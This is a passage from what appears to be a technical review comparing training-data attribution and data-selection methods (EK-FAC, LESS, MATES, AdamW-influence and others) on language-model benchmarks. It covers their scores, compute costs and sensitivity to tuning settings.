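| Plain gradient products | 0.77, 0.47 | 0.79, 0.47 | 0.30, 0.23 |
| EK-FAC | 0.77, 0.47 | 0.88, 0.49 | too large |

BM25 did better than gradient methods in earlier tests on real facts, but here it mostly did worse. On the largest model, gradients scaled to unit length scored almost exactly the same as representation similarity, which takes less computation. The results are therefore less clear-cut than Jiao and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines.

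EK-FAC's rank depends on both the model and the metric. Out of seven methods, it rose from sixth on Pythia to first on Llama-3.2-1B by MRR, but only from fifth to fourth by recall. A few passages near the top of the list can change MRR a lot without much affecting recall. The results for plain gradient products are easier to interpret because both metrics fell sharply on the largest model, while both rose for unit-length gradients.

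The methods' results were closer together when choosing training data. Jiao and colleagues started from an early and a later checkpoint of a 1-billion-parameter model, trained each for 200 more steps on the data each method selected, and averaged accuracy over seven tasks.

| Method | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.7% | 49.8% | 1 |
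| BM25 | 47.5% | 50.3% | 1 |
| Gradients at unit length | 47.6% | 50.3% | 11 |
| MATES | 47.8% | 50.1% | 1.13 |
| Classifier for educational text | 47.7% | 50.6% | 1.07 |

MATES, which trains a small text model to predict influence, ranked first at the early checkpoint and last among the non-random methods at the later one. All these leads are at most about one percentage point, and part of them may come from tuning. Jiao and colleagues added random noise to the scores before selecting the highest, to avoid choosing too many similar documents. They tried up to four noise levels for each method and reported the best result, whereas random choice has no noise level to tune. With too much or too little noise, a method could do worse than random choice.

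An 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on data selected by LESS scored 60.0, 59.5 and 64.2 per cent on three target tasks. With randomly chosen data, it averaged 60.2, 59.6 and 65.6 per cent. LESS therefore did not help in choosing fine-tuning data for this model, the largest in the comparison, even though it was the estimator that most reliably ranked a correct passage first on that model.

### A shared hardware budget

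*dattri-LLM* comes closest to a comparison at equal compute. Every method had the same GPU, memory and disk space. Liu and colleagues trained three language models for 16 steps on 512 short passages, then removed each of 50 passages in turn and measured the change in loss on 64 queries. Each cell gives the rank correlation with the measured changes, followed by the seconds needed for all 64 queries.

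| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845, 1,137 | out of memory | out of memory |
| AdamW-influence, larger samples | 0.762, 28 | 0.639, 103 | 0.633, 170 |
| AdamW-influence, smaller samples | 0.680, 10 | 0.526, 51 | 0.437, 73 |
| MAGIC | 0.833, 1,265 | out of memory | out of memory |
| SOURCE | 0.773, 846 | 0.275, 28,026 | out of disk space |
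| EK-FAC, full | 0.664, 17 | 0.434, 447 | 0.402, 3,444 |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699, 15 | 0.420, 50 | 0.303, 126 |
| TrackStar | 0.523, 34 | 0.332, 289 | 0.374, 368 |

In Deng and colleagues' 2026 study, AdamW-influence, the formula for AdamW, did better than the formula for plain gradient descent. The faster versions use ten random samples of each layer's parameters, with 512 or 8,192 parameters per sample.

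SOURCE's rank changed the most. It scored well ahead of EK-FAC and TrackStar on GPT-2, but on Qwen it took almost eight hours and scored lower than both. EK-FAC's scores fell as the models grew, although it stayed ahead of TrackStar in its full version.

At similar running times, AdamW-influence generally did best. On Qwen, AdamW-influence scored 0.526 and compressed EK-FAC scored 0.420, each in about 50 seconds. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence scored 0.762 and TrackStar scored 0.523, each in about 30 seconds. However, these times exclude the training run, during which AdamW-influence must record the optimiser's state. The same research group developed AdamW-influence and the software that runs it. With only 50 removals and one training run per model, small differences, such as the one between MAGIC and the full version of AdamW-influence, may be due to chance.

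Software has a large effect on speed. Liu and colleagues also ran full EK-FAC in Bergson, where it produced almost the same scores as in their own library but took about ten times as long (171 seconds on GPT-2 and 4,560 seconds on Qwen). A tenfold difference in speed between two estimators may come from the quality of the code.

### How much a lead depends on settings

Even on a single budget, the size of the samples can change which estimator does best. On GPT-2, AdamW-influence beat both versions of EK-FAC with the larger samples but lost to the compressed version with the smaller ones. On OLMo, its lead over full EK-FAC was 0.23 with the larger samples and 0.04 with the smaller ones.

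Compression raised EK-FAC's score from 0.664 to 0.699 on GPT-2 but lowered it from 0.402 to 0.303 on OLMo. A researcher who chose the amount of compression on GPT-2 and kept it for OLMo would have underrated EK-FAC.

Influence functions are also sensitive to damping, as Deng and colleagues note in their survey. For every model, Liu and colleagues set EK-FAC's damping to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Using the same rule throughout is fairer than tuning only some of the methods, but the rule may suit some models better than others. Jiang and colleagues mostly used default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning could change their results.

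Tuning could therefore explain many of the smaller advantages of specialised methods. D-TRAK's advantage over TRAK on image generators shrank when TRAK used its best checkpoint and more noise levels, and a different way of combining scores nearly removed the differences between layers in Mistral. Tuning is a much less likely explanation for the speed of nearest-neighbour Shapley values, which come from an exact formula.

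### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these benchmarks tests an ensemble of decision trees. OpenDataVal includes a single decision tree, but only in the two detection tasks. The comparison of tree estimators on 22 datasets covers four boosting libraries but no neural networks. Feldman and Zhang's method could connect results on trees with results on neural networks, because it works unchanged on both. Comparing it with BoostIn on boosted trees and with EK-FAC on a network, at equal computing time in each case, would show whether specialised estimators gain more over a general one on trees than on networks.

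None of these benchmarks compares an estimator specialised to one model family or data type with a general one at equal compute. OpenDataVal uses 1,000 models for several of the methods that rely on repeated training, but not for the Shapley methods. *dattri-LLM* runs every estimator on the same hardware, but AdamW-influence is specialised to an optimiser, and EK-FAC to layers that most networks have. Adding TracIn-WE to that experiment would directly test whether, for text, word embeddings give a better estimate than a sample of all the parameters in the same time.
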